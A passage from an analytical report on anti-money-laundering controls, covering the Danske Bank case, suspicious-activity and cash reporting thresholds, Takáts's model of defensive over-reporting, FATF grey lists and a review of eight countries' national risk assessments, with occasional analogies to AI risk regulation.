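The same month, a branch memo recommended bond trades as a cheap way for clients of unregulated intermediaries to move money out of Russia. An early draft acknowledged that launderers could use the trades, but a branch manager had that passage removed.

By early 2014 head office understood that the controls had failed, but within months it seems to have decided that the criticism mostly concerned the past. It did not report the problem to the authorities. In the first half of 2015, the branch apparently still planned to keep most of the customers. Danske began to close the portfolio properly only after the branch had lost the last bank that handled its dollar payments and the Estonian regulator had intervened. It closed the final accounts in early 2016, about two years after Wilkinson's email.

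In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. It admitted misleading American banks about the branch's customers and controls to keep its access to the US financial system. By contrast, the 2018 inquiry had mainly examined how reassuring information misled people inside Danske.

### How much three failures can prove

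A defender of AML ratings could rightly object that these cases are famous because they went wrong. Banks assess many products, countries and customers without such failures, so the three cases show how the method can fail but not how often it does. *Danske Bank Money Laundering Case Study* (Reiners and Smith, 2019), for example, is meant for bank directors who want to avoid Danske's mistakes, and it does not need a failure rate for that purpose.

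Hindsight also makes the right decision look easier than it was. Danske's managers received favorable audits and inspections along with the warnings, and before 2014 they could have believed the favorable reports in good faith. That excuse is less convincing for HSBC, because the warnings concerned the same country the bank had rated. It hardly applies to Commonwealth Bank after July 2015, because by then the bank itself had rated the risk high.

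The selection of cases could also hide failures. AUSTRAC found the missing cash reports because another report happened to mention two of the deposits. Other banks' machines may have had the same weakness. Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in 2018 that it was the first Australian bank to set an account-based daily limit of A$10,000 on such machines. Competitors may have had other safeguards, but a count of court cases would not show whether they did.

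To estimate how often ratings fail, a regulator could choose cases before knowing how they turned out. It could list every new product that a country's banks launched in one year, record which ones the banks assessed beforehand and how they rated them, and check several years later for abuse. It would also have to search products with low ratings as thoroughly as the others, because undetected abuse would make a low rating seem accurate.

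We can also learn from failures by comparing decisions within a single case. In 2013 JPMorgan decided to stop handling the branch's dollar payments because of AML concerns, although it had less access to the branch's customer files than Danske did. Another bank apparently agreed to take on the branch's business. Danske could have responded to JPMorgan's decision by suspending the riskiest accounts until it finished its review.

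## Suspicion reports, cash thresholds and country lists as triggers for action

Danske's managers received many warnings but had no rule for deciding which required action. An *escalation threshold* provides such a rule. It is a condition set in advance that, once met, requires stronger safeguards, a report or a halt.

AML triggers vary widely in how much judgment they allow. US banks must report transactions that they have reason to find suspicious, and they must report cash transactions above $10,000 even if nothing seems wrong. The FATF grades countries' controls and publicly lists some of the weakest performers. Authorities can use all of these triggers without proof of a crime. But banks respond by reporting too much or withdrawing from whole countries to protect themselves, and criminals split their deposits to stay under the limit.

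### The duty to report a suspicion

The US rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies to transactions of at least $5,000. A bank must file a suspicious activity report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or someone is trying to disguise its origin.
- Someone designed the transaction to evade AML rules.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

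Attempted transactions count too, so a bank may have to report a payment it refused. No minimum amount applies to crimes by the bank's own insiders, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners.

The words "reason to suspect" mean that a bank can break the rule without suspecting anything, if the facts should have made it suspicious. The condition about unusual transactions matters most for new risks, because it lets a bank report a scheme nobody has described before, as long as the bank knows what is normal for the customer.

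The bank has 30 days to file a suspicion report after it first detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it needs longer to identify a suspect. If the laundering is still going on, it must also telephone the police immediately. It may not tell the customer or anyone else outside the permitted channels that a report exists. If it receives a subpoena for the report, it must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN. The law protects the bank and its staff from liability for reporting, even if the customer turns out to be innocent.

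A bank can therefore face a penalty for failing to report but not for reporting too much.

### How many reports investigators use

US institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (more than 13,000 a day) in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

It is much less clear how many of the reports are useful. Authorized users searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times that year, but one search may return many reports or none. FinCEN does not say what share of suspicious activity reports investigators opened. Of the about 1,400 users who answered a satisfaction survey, 90% said the data helped them identify new leads, but FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may limit the survey's value.

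FBI figures give a rough minimum for the share of suspicious activity reports that prove useful. People under investigation in five FBI programs (financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and transnational organized crime) appeared in about 20,000 of the year's reports, or 0.4% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because other agencies also use the reports and a report filed in 2025 may become useful in 2030.

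### Takáts's model of crying wolf

The economist Előd Takáts examined what happens when banks face penalties only for silence. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modeled a single transaction that may or may not be laundering. A journal published Takáts's final version in 2011. The model has four steps:

1. The bank pays to monitor the transaction and receives a signal, high or low, of how suspicious it is. The signal is usually right.
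2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The report cannot convey how strong the suspicion is.
3. The government sees only whether there is a report and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

A low signal does not completely rule out laundering. The bank will therefore report even a transaction with a low signal if silence costs more on average, which happens when:

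Probability of laundering × chance the government proves it × fine > cost of a report

Suppose, for example, that 100 of 10,000 transactions are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. The bank gets a high signal for 90 of the laundering transactions and 990 of the 9,900 legal ones. If it reports only these 1,080, one report in 12 concerns laundering.

Among the other 8,920 transactions, only 10 (about 0.11%) are laundering. Suppose a report costs $100 and the government would prove 5% of unreported laundering. Once the fine exceeds about $1.8 million, the bank saves money by reporting these transactions too. It then reports all 10,000, and only one report in 100 concerns laundering.

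Investigators who have time for 500 reports can expect to find about 42 cases of laundering if the bank reports selectively, but only 5 if it reports everything. They would also find 5 by picking transactions at random, so reporting everything does not help them choose whom to investigate.

Very low fines don't work either, because the bank would rather pay an occasional fine than monitor its customers. As fines increase, detection therefore rises at first and then falls. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the Laffer curve, which shows tax revenue falling if tax rates rise too far.

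Takáts's model implies that the government should lower the fine for failing to report when laundering does more harm. More harmful laundering warrants more investigation, which makes the government more likely to discover that a bank failed to report. The lower fine then keeps the bank from reporting everything. Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole, or guaranteeing banks with good reporting records a period without fines.

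Cheaper reporting makes the problem worse. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the bank in the example would report everything once the fine passed about $180,000. Lawmakers who require AI developers to report incidents could face the same problem if developers can generate reports automatically.

### The evidence for and against the model

Takáts tested the model against US data from 1996 to 2004. Total fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. But federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered were roughly stable.

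In 2005, FinCEN complained of "defensive filing". It feared that banks thought they were safer filing "more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

This evidence fits the model but does not establish that excessive reporting caused the decline. Prosecutors may have changed their priorities, particularly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The data also cover only cases in which money laundering was the most serious charge, so they leave out reports that helped convict someone of drug trafficking or tax fraud. Takáts describes the evidence as scattered and offers his policy ideas as suggestions.

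A later Italian study with a stronger design, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened. Higher-quality reports also increased, which would not have happened if banks had been filing only to protect themselves.

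The Italian result shows that more pressure does not always produce worse reports. This is compatible with the model, in which moderate pressure makes a bank monitor properly and only excessive pressure makes it report indiscriminately. Pressure on Italian banks may have been low enough that increasing it still improved their reports. Inspectors can also criticize poor reports, whereas the fines in the model punish only missing ones. A regulator that wanted to avoid indiscriminate reporting could therefore review the quality of reports as well as penalize banks for failing to file them.

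Report counts are also a poor measure of crime if banks file more reports when they fear fines, which is a problem for governments that use the counts in risk ratings.

### Reports that become useful later

The main counterargument is that investigators usually search the database for the name of someone they already suspect. They rarely read each new report to decide whether to open a case, as the model assumes. Useless reports about other people do little harm because they don't appear in the search results.

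Figures from the US tax authority support this argument. IRS (2026) reported that only 11.7% of its criminal investigations in the 2025 fiscal year began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US AML law. But almost 89% had a filing about the main suspect. A report that prompted no action when the bank filed it may later help investigators identify an account or an accomplice.

However, a link between a suspect and a report does not prove that the report helped. The report may have repeated what investigators already knew, or the bank may have filed it because investigators had started asking about the customer. The same argument would also justify collecting almost any record about anyone, since it might be useful someday.

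A lack of staff may also explain why so many reports go unused. Peter Reuter and Mirko Nazzari, who study AML, discussed this in the Regulatory Ramblings podcast *How Well Does AML Work?*, whose notes describe a "firehose" of reports and under-resourced agencies. If staffing is the problem, hiring analysts might help more than reducing the number of reports.

For a risk that has not materialized, the value of keeping suspicion reports for later use depends on how much harm the first incident would do. An archive of reports helps police solve a fraud and perhaps prevent the next one. It helps much less if the first incident is a catastrophe, because somebody has to notice the warning beforehand. Too many false alarms are therefore a more serious problem in a system meant to prevent rare disasters than in one meant to support prosecutions.

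### The $10,000 cash report

A bank must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not it suspects anything. The rule is easy to apply and audit, which is why an Australian court could count exactly 53,506 late reports at Commonwealth Bank under a similar rule.

The cash threshold is also easy to evade, because everyone knows the number. A drug dealer with $45,000 can deposit $9,000 on each of five days or send five people to different branches. Banks call this "structuring" or "smurfing". In 1987 the US Treasury began requiring banks to add together a customer's cash transactions on the same day if they know the transactions belong together. This rule catches five deposits made on one day but not deposits spread over five days.

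The suspicion rule partly fills this gap, since deliberately avoiding a cash report is a reason for a suspicious activity report. Takáts notes that the United States introduced suspicious activity reports in 1996 because of such weaknesses in fixed rules. Launderers can't look up what will make a bank suspicious, so they find it harder to stay just within the limit.

The two rules can also lead to more reports about innocent people. If a shopkeeper deposits $11,000, the bank files a cash report. If the shopkeeper deposits $9,500, the bank may file a suspicious activity report because the deposit appears to avoid the limit. Anthony (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, told Congress that transactions below $10,000 were among the most common reasons for suspicious activity reports, while only 0.013% of reports concerned terrorism.

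### Five decades of inflation

Treasury set the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, calculated that an adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Inflation had therefore cut the threshold's real value by 86%.

Because the cash-reporting limit has not kept up with inflation, it now covers many ordinary transactions as well as exceptionally large ones. Institutions filed 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year. GAO found that an inflation-adjusted limit would have eliminated at least 90% of cash reports in every year since 2014. It also found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's main portal to open only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 through 2023. Some agencies download the data into their own systems. GAO included those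 systems only for 2023, and found that agencies had accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports that year.

The case for keeping the limit is that reports of small amounts appear in investigations. In nearly half of the cases that IRS investigators opened in the 2025 fiscal year, the main suspect had a cash report for less than $20,000. The median amounts in the reports they used were around $12,000. But these suspects may also have had larger reports, and the IRS figures do not show how many cases would have failed without the smaller ones.

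Even a modest increase in the reporting thresholds would greatly reduce the number of reports. An earlier GAO report cited a FinCEN analysis of doubling both the $10,000 threshold for cash reports and the $5,000 minimum for suspicious activity reports. With those changes, banks would have filed 65% fewer cash reports in 2018, but only 21% fewer suspicious activity reports. Law enforcement agencies worried about losing intelligence.

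### Does anyone update the thresholds?

Ansari's claim that AML reporting thresholds are "calibrated and updated over time rather than fixed in legislation" is only half true of the US cash limit. Congress let Treasury change the figure by regulation at any time, but Treasury left it unchanged for more than 50 years.

Congress required Treasury, in a law that took effect in January 2021, to review the thresholds and report back within a year. Members of both parties were still pressing FinCEN's director to raise the cash limit in July 2026 (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was working on increases to both the cash and suspicion thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The department was also considering how long a bank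 had known the customer.

FinCEN has moved faster with temporary local orders. In March 2025 it told money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, in parts of California and Texas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. It later raised that figure to $1,000. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) reported in September that certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico had to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. These orders illustrate calibration better than the national rule does, because FinCEN can match them to a particular threat and let them expire.

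In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed that banks keep records of some cross-border transfers starting at $250 instead of $3,000. FinCEN proposed the same reduction in the threshold at which information must accompany a transfer. The agencies withdrew the proposals in November 2026, leaving both thresholds at $3,000 (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026).

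Officials with the power to update numerical thresholds for AI may not use it, so governments could write a review date into the rule, or a formula that adjusts the number automatically. A formula works well for inflation, which statisticians measure every month, but it would be harder to write one that tracks how dangerous a given amount of computing power has become.

### FinCEN's reforms

FinCEN has also begun to reduce the pressure to file reports. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified that a transaction close to $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. They added that banks need not document every decision not to file one. Both changes should discourage defensive filing, because a bank that must explain in writing why it did not file a report may find it easier to file one.

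In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader reform of the AML programs that banks and other financial institutions must run. Institutions could concentrate on their most serious risks, and regulators would judge programs more by their results. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, once a bank has set up a proper program, regulators would generally take major action only over "significant or systemic failures". FinCEN also acknowledged that no institution can detect every illicit transaction.

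In Takáts's model, this would reduce the expected penalty for missing a single case, so banks would have less reason to report transactions they don't find suspicious. But some banks might also reduce their monitoring. HSBC's failure to monitor transfers from Mexico was systemic, so regulators could still have punished it under the proposed standard, but they might have found it harder to intervene while the problem looked small.

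The proposal did not change the reporting thresholds and had not taken effect by late October 2026. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a continuing debate over whether the proposal would make supervision smarter or just weaker. FinCEN has also postponed AML duties for investment advisers until January 2028.

### The FATF's grey and black lists

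The FATF's response to countries with weak controls becomes stricter in stages. A country that does badly in an evaluation normally gets a one-year observation period to fix the problems. If it makes too little progress, the FATF can place it under "increased monitoring", better known as the grey list, with an action plan and deadlines. The most serious cases go on the black list, and the FATF calls on all countries to apply extra checks to business with them, and sometimes to restrict that business. North Korea, Iran and Myanmar have all been on the black list.

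In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, any one of these results could start the process:

- One of the two lowest grades on at least 20 of the FATF's 40 recommendations
- One of the two lowest grades on at least three of six core recommendations, such as those on checking customers and reporting suspicions
- The lowest grade on at least six of the 11 measures of effectiveness
- One of the two lowest grades on at least nine of those 11 measures, including at least two of the lowest

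In 2024 the FATF decided to give priority to its own members, to high-income countries, and to countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. The least developed countries can now get a two-year observation period.

These criteria mostly measure vulnerability. A country can be put on the grey list without any known case of laundering, which makes the list a useful precedent for risks that have not yet materialized. But a country with good laws can stay off the list while a lot of dirty money passes through its banks; the Danske Bank scandal, for example, put neither Denmark nor Estonia on it.

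*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimates that greylisting reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP in emerging and developing economies. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found that greylisted countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments but sent about as many as before. Countries are not listed at random, and one with failing controls may lose investors for other reasons, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

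The threat of such losses gives governments a strong reason to reform, and some countries have left the list. AMLP Forum, a network for AML professionals, reported that the FATF had removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and had warned Vietnam about slow progress.

Critics object that banks respond by abandoning entire countries, a practice called "de-risking". The FATF instead tells banks to judge customers individually, and it does not require extra checks merely because a country is on the grey list. But EU banks must apply extra checks to business with countries on the EU's own high-risk list, which largely follows the FATF's.

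A bank may decide that the checks cost more than the business is worth. Suppose it earns $200,000 a year from a small foreign bank and fears a $50 million fine if that bank turns out to handle criminal money. If the annual chance of such a fine exceeds 0.4%, the bank makes more money on average by closing the account. The bank risks a penalty for missing a criminal but not for turning away honest customers, as with suspicion reports. Much of the harm falls on migrants who send money home and charities that work in poor countries.

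Withdrawal can also make crime harder to detect. People who lose access to banks may use cash or informal money dealers, who keep fewer records for authorities to examine. The country might then report fewer suspicious transactions even if laundering increased. But banks also leave small markets because profits are low, so the lists are not responsible for every closed account.

The United States sometimes acts against individual institutions instead. In June 2025 FinCEN acted against three Mexican firms, CIBanco, Intercam and Vector, using a power created to combat fentanyl trafficking. In October it cut Cambodia's Huione Group off from the US financial system. Such measures do less harm to honest customers elsewhere in the country, but FinCEN needs evidence about a particular firm, which it will not have if nobody has detected the abuse.

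### How the triggers compare

| Trigger | Information required | How people evade it | Error it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity report | What is normal for the customer and whether there is an innocent explanation | Making criminal payments look ordinary, or choosing a bank that monitors poorly | False alarms, if the penalty for silence is high |
| Cash report above $10,000 | The amount of cash and whose transaction it is | Splitting deposits across days, people or banks | False alarms, increasingly so as inflation lowers the real limit |
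| FATF grey and black lists | Evaluators' grades for a country's laws and their effectiveness | Moving money through countries that are not listed | Excessive caution toward honest customers in listed countries |

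## What a review of eight countries' risk assessments found

The three bank failures show how risk ratings can go wrong. A study of national risk assessments gives a better idea of how good the ratings usually are, because its authors chose countries they expected to do well.

*National Assessments of Money Laundering Risks* (Ferwerda and Reuter, 2022), published by the World Bank, examined 11 assessments that eight governments had published before 2020. Ferwerda and Reuter, academics who study money laundering, concluded that none of the governments had produced a well-founded and comprehensive risk assessment.

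### How the authors chose and compared the assessments

The eight countries were Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The IMF considers all eight financial sectors systemically important, and the authors expected these governments to be among the most capable. The sample therefore cannot show how a typical country performs, but the faults are unlikely to be due to a shortage of money or trained officials.

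The authors recorded each assessment's concepts, data sources, methods of analysis and results. They also interviewed people who had worked on the Canadian, Italian, Dutch, Swiss and UK assessments. They did not try to check whether individual ratings were correct, which would have required knowing how much money criminals launder in each sector. At a minimum, they expected an assessment to show which sectors are riskier than others, because governments need this information to decide where to send inspectors.

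### Threat findings that changed nothing

Every country except Japan included an explicit threat assessment, but only Switzerland's threat findings affected its sector ratings. The Swiss used a formula that measured how closely a sector's transactions resembled known suspicious ones, for example in amount and country of origin. Ferwerda and Reuter considered the formula debatable.

Canada, Italy and the UK referred to threats when they presented their ratings, but they gave every sector the same threat level, which cannot change the order of the sectors. In the European Commission's formula, for example, a threat score of 3 for every sector would add 1.2 points to each total, and vulnerability alone would decide the ranking. No country used its threat findings to support a policy recommendation.

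| Country | Main source | Threat findings changed sector ratings? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Expert opinion | No | Ratings for sectors and products |
| Italy | Expert opinion | No | Priorities for action in 20 sectors |
| Japan | Unclear | No | A list of low-risk transactions |
| Netherlands | Expert opinion | No | Ratings for 10 laundering methods |
| Singapore | Unclear | No | A list of more vulnerable sectors |
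| Switzerland | Suspicious activity reports | Yes | Ratings for 18 sectors |
| UK | Expert opinion | No | Ratings for 9 sectors and 3 payment methods |
| US | Closed criminal cases | No sector ratings | A list of laundering methods that are hard to catch |

None of the countries defined "high risk". Canada applied the label to 16 of 27 sectors or products and the UK to 3 of 12, but this does not mean Canada was more exposed. Canada rated only inherent risk, and officials in the two countries may have used the word differently.

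The United States had some of the best data, about 5,000 closed money laundering cases, but its published assessment used them only as illustrations and included no table summarizing them.

Only the Netherlands described its method fully, including the scripts for its expert workshops. Poor documentation also caused problems inside governments. The team responsible for Canada's second assessment said it did not know exactly how its predecessors had carried out the first, because those staff had left the department. If officials cannot repeat the earlier method, they cannot tell whether a new rating reflects a change in the risk or in how they measured it.

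### How Canada, Italy and the Netherlands consulted experts

Expert opinion is often the best evidence available on money laundering, and researchers have developed procedures, known as expert elicitation, for collecting it. These include testing whether people know the subject, wording questions carefully and deciding in advance how to handle disagreement. Ferwerda and Reuter found that most of the countries did not follow these procedures when they consulted experts.

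In Canada, experts received basic facts about crimes and sectors and rated them in a workshop. When they disagreed, the officials writing the assessment listened to the arguments and decided whose opinion to adopt. The reviewers learned this from an interview because the published assessment did not mention it. Italy told its experts to keep talking until they reached a consensus. The Netherlands selected ten main threats through an email survey and held two workshops to score them. It reported how much the scores varied, then used the simple average.

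Italy's rule can give too much influence to whoever is most senior or most forceful. The review cites experiments from 1978 with ten groups of four people, in which combining opinions without discussion produced the best estimates, although participants trusted the results of face-to-face discussion more. On that evidence, the Dutch were right to use an average. They were also right to report the variation, because scores of 1, 1, 4 and 4 have the same average as scores of 2, 2, 3 and 3 but show much more disagreement.

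The Dutch survey had a different fault. It asked experts to choose the ten threats with the "greatest potential impact", and the workshops then scored the impact of those ten. Impact therefore counted twice, and it is unclear how much weight the experts gave to how often criminals used each method.

None of the eight national assessments recorded how confident the experts were in their answers, although the Dutch did so in a later exercise for their overseas territories. A customs officer asked about casinos may be guessing, and averaging the answers gives that guess the same weight as a casino inspector's answer. Experts may also interpret the same question differently. A drug investigator might name banks as the riskiest sector after seeing dealers deposit cash there, while an analyst at a financial intelligence unit might name lawyers because they rarely file reports. The review recommends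 questioning investigators and regulators separately.

### Reports and cases without a base rate

Japan, Singapore and Switzerland looked for patterns in suspicious activity reports without comparing them with ordinary transactions. Ferwerda and Reuter illustrate the problem with a hypothetical example. If 50% of Canada's suspicious activity reports involve money from the United States, the US may look like a high-risk country. But if 75% of all transactions come from the US, the same figure suggests that it is a low-risk one. The comparison is:

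(0.50 / 0.75) ÷ (0.50 / 0.25) = 1/3

A transaction from the US is a third as likely to lead to a report as one from elsewhere. The review suggests taking a sample of all transactions in a sector and looking at how the reported ones differ.

This correction works only if banks examine both groups equally well. HSBC's US arm did not monitor most transfers from Mexico, so a low rate of reports would have made Mexico look safe. An assessor using report rates therefore needs to know which transactions the banks checked.

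Closed criminal cases are also hard to interpret. Japan treated them as evidence of how criminals launder money, whereas the UK treated them as evidence of what its police had chosen to investigate. They reflect both, and separating the two would take a lot of research. The UK was the only one of the eight to discuss the limits of its knowledge. It acknowledged that its police knew most about cash because they had spent years investigating cash and the drug trade, so its assessment probably gave cash too much emphasis.

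### Launderers move to the weakest sector

Under the FATF's method, assessors score threat and vulnerability separately, as if neither affected the other. Ferwerda and Reuter use floods to explain when this is reasonable. New Orleans is likely to flood, so it spends heavily on levees. Washington, DC, is unlikely to flood and spends little, which leaves it more vulnerable. Separate scoring is still reasonable here because Washington's low spending does not make a flood there more likely, and New Orleans's levees have no effect on Washington.

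Launderers, by contrast, can compare sectors and choose the easiest. The review therefore suggests comparing New Orleans with its neighbors instead. If nearby Jefferson builds stronger levees, it may escape a flood that then does more damage in New Orleans. Jefferson's assessment would show an improvement even if the region were worse off.

Suppose criminals launder $80 million a year through banks and $20 million through currency exchange offices. Stricter checks at banks then drive $30 million to the exchange offices, so each sector handles $50 million. The total is still $100 million, but the exchange offices' share has risen from 20% to 50% even though their own controls have not changed. An assessor who updated only the banks' score would wrongly conclude that the country had become safer.

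The same thing can happen between countries, since stricter rules in Luxembourg could increase laundering in Switzerland. National assessments cover money that arrives from abroad but generally ignore money that leaves to be laundered elsewhere. *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* argues that countries should also assess the risks they pose to others. Casinos in Macau, for example, may help corrupt officials in mainland China even if they cause little crime in Macau. Stronger safeguards on one AI model could similarly push malicious users toward another developer's model, and neither company would see this if it assessed only its own model.

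Inherent risk is also harder to define because threat depends on vulnerability. To estimate it for casinos in Italy, experts must imagine a world without AML controls. If Italian casinos were the only businesses without controls, criminals might bring in more money than the casinos' current turnover. If no business in Italy had controls, most criminals would probably use banks, which are faster and easier, and casinos would attract less dirty money than they do now. Their residual risk would then be higher than their inherent risk, which the FATF's method does not allow.

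Ferwerda and Reuter therefore advise governments, for now, to estimate only the current risk. An AI developer has an easier task in one respect, because it can test a model's capabilities without safeguards. It would still have to guess how many people would try to misuse the unprotected model.

### Measuring risk in money

The authors' main proposal is to define risk in a way that assessors can measure:

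Risk = number of laundering events in a year × average amount laundered per event

A sector with 2,000 events averaging $5,000 has a risk of $10 million, and one with 20 events averaging $1 million has a risk of $20 million. The second sector would rank higher although laundering there is much rarer. Threats and vulnerabilities would matter only as reasons to expect more or less laundering.

Risk assessments usually multiply the probability of a harmful event by its consequences. Ferwerda and Reuter replace probability with frequency because money laundering happens many times a day. They replace consequences with the amount of money laundered because researchers have listed 25 possible harms from laundering but have reliably measured none. Ferwerda and Reuter assume that harm increases with the amount, which they present as a simplification.

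In its 2025 toolkit for national risk assessments, the FATF gives a reason to doubt this assumption. Fraud generates more money than drug trafficking, but many countries rate drug trafficking as the greater threat, perhaps because they rightly consider the damage to people's lives. Ferwerda and Reuter accept that police may care more about some crimes than others, but they argue that every laundered dollar is the same to a bank supervisor.

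For a risk that has not yet materialized, the formula gives zero until the first event. The older formula, which uses probability and consequences, works better. Ferwerda and Reuter also think the FATF borrowed the concepts of threat and vulnerability from terrorism assessments, where they fit better. Terrorist attacks are rare, so it makes sense to ask first whether somebody will attack and then whether they would succeed. A catastrophe caused by deliberate misuse of AI would resemble a terrorist attack more than routine laundering, so this part of their criticism applies less to AI.

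### Better questions and mystery shoppers

Ferwerda and Reuter also suggest testing whether experts' answers are consistent. An assessor could ask an expert whether an attempt to launder $20,000 is more likely to be detected at a bank or a casino, then ask the same about a bank and a real estate deal, and about a real estate deal and a casino. If the expert ranks banks above casinos, casinos above real estate, and real estate above banks, the answers contradict each other, and the assessor has reason to trust the expert's other answers less.

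In another exercise, used in World Bank workshops, experts market their own country to a criminal as a place to launder money and recommend the best methods. According to the review, this has often led to more realistic conclusions than filling in the Bank's spreadsheets.

For a 2011 World Bank study, researchers used "mystery shopping", posing as suspicious customers to test whether businesses followed the rules. They emailed firms in several countries and asked them to set up shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide who owns money. Firms in the US and the UK were much more willing to break the rules than those in the British Virgin Islands and the Bahamas, which are notorious for financial secrecy. A country's reputation was therefore a poor guide to whether its firms followed the rules.

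Mystery shopping can also help estimate how often a system detects abuse. Assessors need that rate to judge whether a lack of recorded cases reflects a lack of abuse. If researchers made 50 suspicious-looking deposits and banks reported 10 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 20%. Real launderers may be better at avoiding suspicion, so the true rate could be lower. But unlike a count of past cases, the test works even where nobody has ever detected a crime.

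The review's other recommendations are mostly about learning from experience. It recommends that governments publish their methods even when the data must stay secret, build databases of proven laundering cases, and set up an international research center on money laundering risk assessment.

### The case for the governments

Governments may have better assessments than the ones they publish. Canada has an unpublished version with more sensitive results, and Italy's public version omits the distribution of crimes. Ferwerda and Reuter reply that they were judging methods, which governments have less reason to hide, and that it is hard to see why a government would publish a version that makes it look less competent. They also obtained Italy's unpublished version. Banks and other firms usually have to rely on the public version anyway.

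The standard used in the review is also disputed. In a foreword, the World Bank's Jean Pesme wrote that the Bank's technical teams define, describe and analyze these risks differently, and called the differences "healthy". A government that followed the FATF's categories could fairly object to being criticized for not using another framework. But a missing definition of "high risk" and a failure to compare suspicious activity reports with ordinary transactions are faults under either approach.

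The authors were sympathetic in some respects. Most of the assessments were first attempts at a task nobody had done well before, and variety can be useful when there is no established method. Both authors had also seen agencies share data and ideas after an assessment brought them together.

The reviewers were less sympathetic about governments' motives. Several participants told them that their government had prepared its assessment for an upcoming FATF evaluation, not because officials thought they needed it. One said he had received no comments after publication and nobody had asked him to explain the findings. Evaluators had still given high marks to the assessments of all six countries they had evaluated by 2019, so these governments had little incentive to do better.

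A shorter, peer-reviewed version, *National assessments of money laundering risks* (2024), concluded more bluntly that none of the eight countries had shown "more than minimal competence at risk assessment", partly because they had not involved professionals in that field.

### Have newer assessments improved?

The FATF's 2024 guidance addresses several of these criticisms. It warns that a sector that files no suspicious activity reports may not understand its duty to file them, and tells countries to consider how reliable each source is. It notes that some countries include risk experts from outside AML. It also recommends that officials review each assessment soon after publication and pass on what they learned, which would help a team in Canada's position.

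Some countries have adopted better practices. Germany asked a criminologist and a sociologist to help it write unbiased questions for companies. The UK distributes its questionnaires through industry bodies instead of supervisors, so that firms can answer honestly without fear of an inspection. Singapore did the kind of cross-checking that Ferwerda and Reuter had found missing. It asked foreign financial intelligence units what threats they saw in Singapore, and their answers largely agreed with its own findings.

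FATF (2025) launched its toolkit that August. Like the guidance, the toolkit is voluntary. It gives advice on four areas that countries find hard to assess: corruption, cryptoassets, companies and trusts, and the informal economy. According to the toolkit, "not enough data" is a useful conclusion because it can prompt further research. The toolkit also suggests that countries explain why they consider a threat unimportant at home when it is common elsewhere. Such explanations would be especially helpful for risks that have not yet materialized, because later assessors could check whether the reasons still held.

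For the toolkit, the FATF's staff reviewed 40 national assessments and found that 16 showed detailed knowledge of laundering schemes. Another 14 described mostly simple cases, and 10 included no complex cases, perhaps because those countries had not found any. The review shows how well countries could describe known schemes, but it did not test how they reached their ratings.

The World Bank's *Lessons Learned from the First Generation of ML/TF Risk Assessments* (2023) was also critical. It drew on 146 country evaluations and on Bank teams' experience of assisting with 114 assessments, so the Bank was partly judging its own work. It concluded that assessments were "not deep" and did not lead to policies based on risk. Timing was part of the problem. Of 26 countries that completed an assessment within three months of the evaluators' visit, 17 had deficiencies in their risk-based policies because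 they had left too little time to act on the results.

Understanding a risk does not guarantee action either. In a sample of 59 countries, the FATF found that fewer than a third of those with good grades for understanding their risks were investigating and prosecuting laundering in line with those risks.

The US published its fifth assessment in March 2026. According to *U.S. 2026 Money Laundering Risk Assessment Reflects Political Priorities* (Zagaris, 2026), it was shorter than the 2024 edition and found that the main threats had not changed. That finding may be accurate, but it is little help in judging whether the method is better. A stronger test would be to repeat Ferwerda and Reuter's original comparison with the same eight countries' later assessments, which they suggested as a way to see whether governments learn.

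### Does the wider system reduce laundering?

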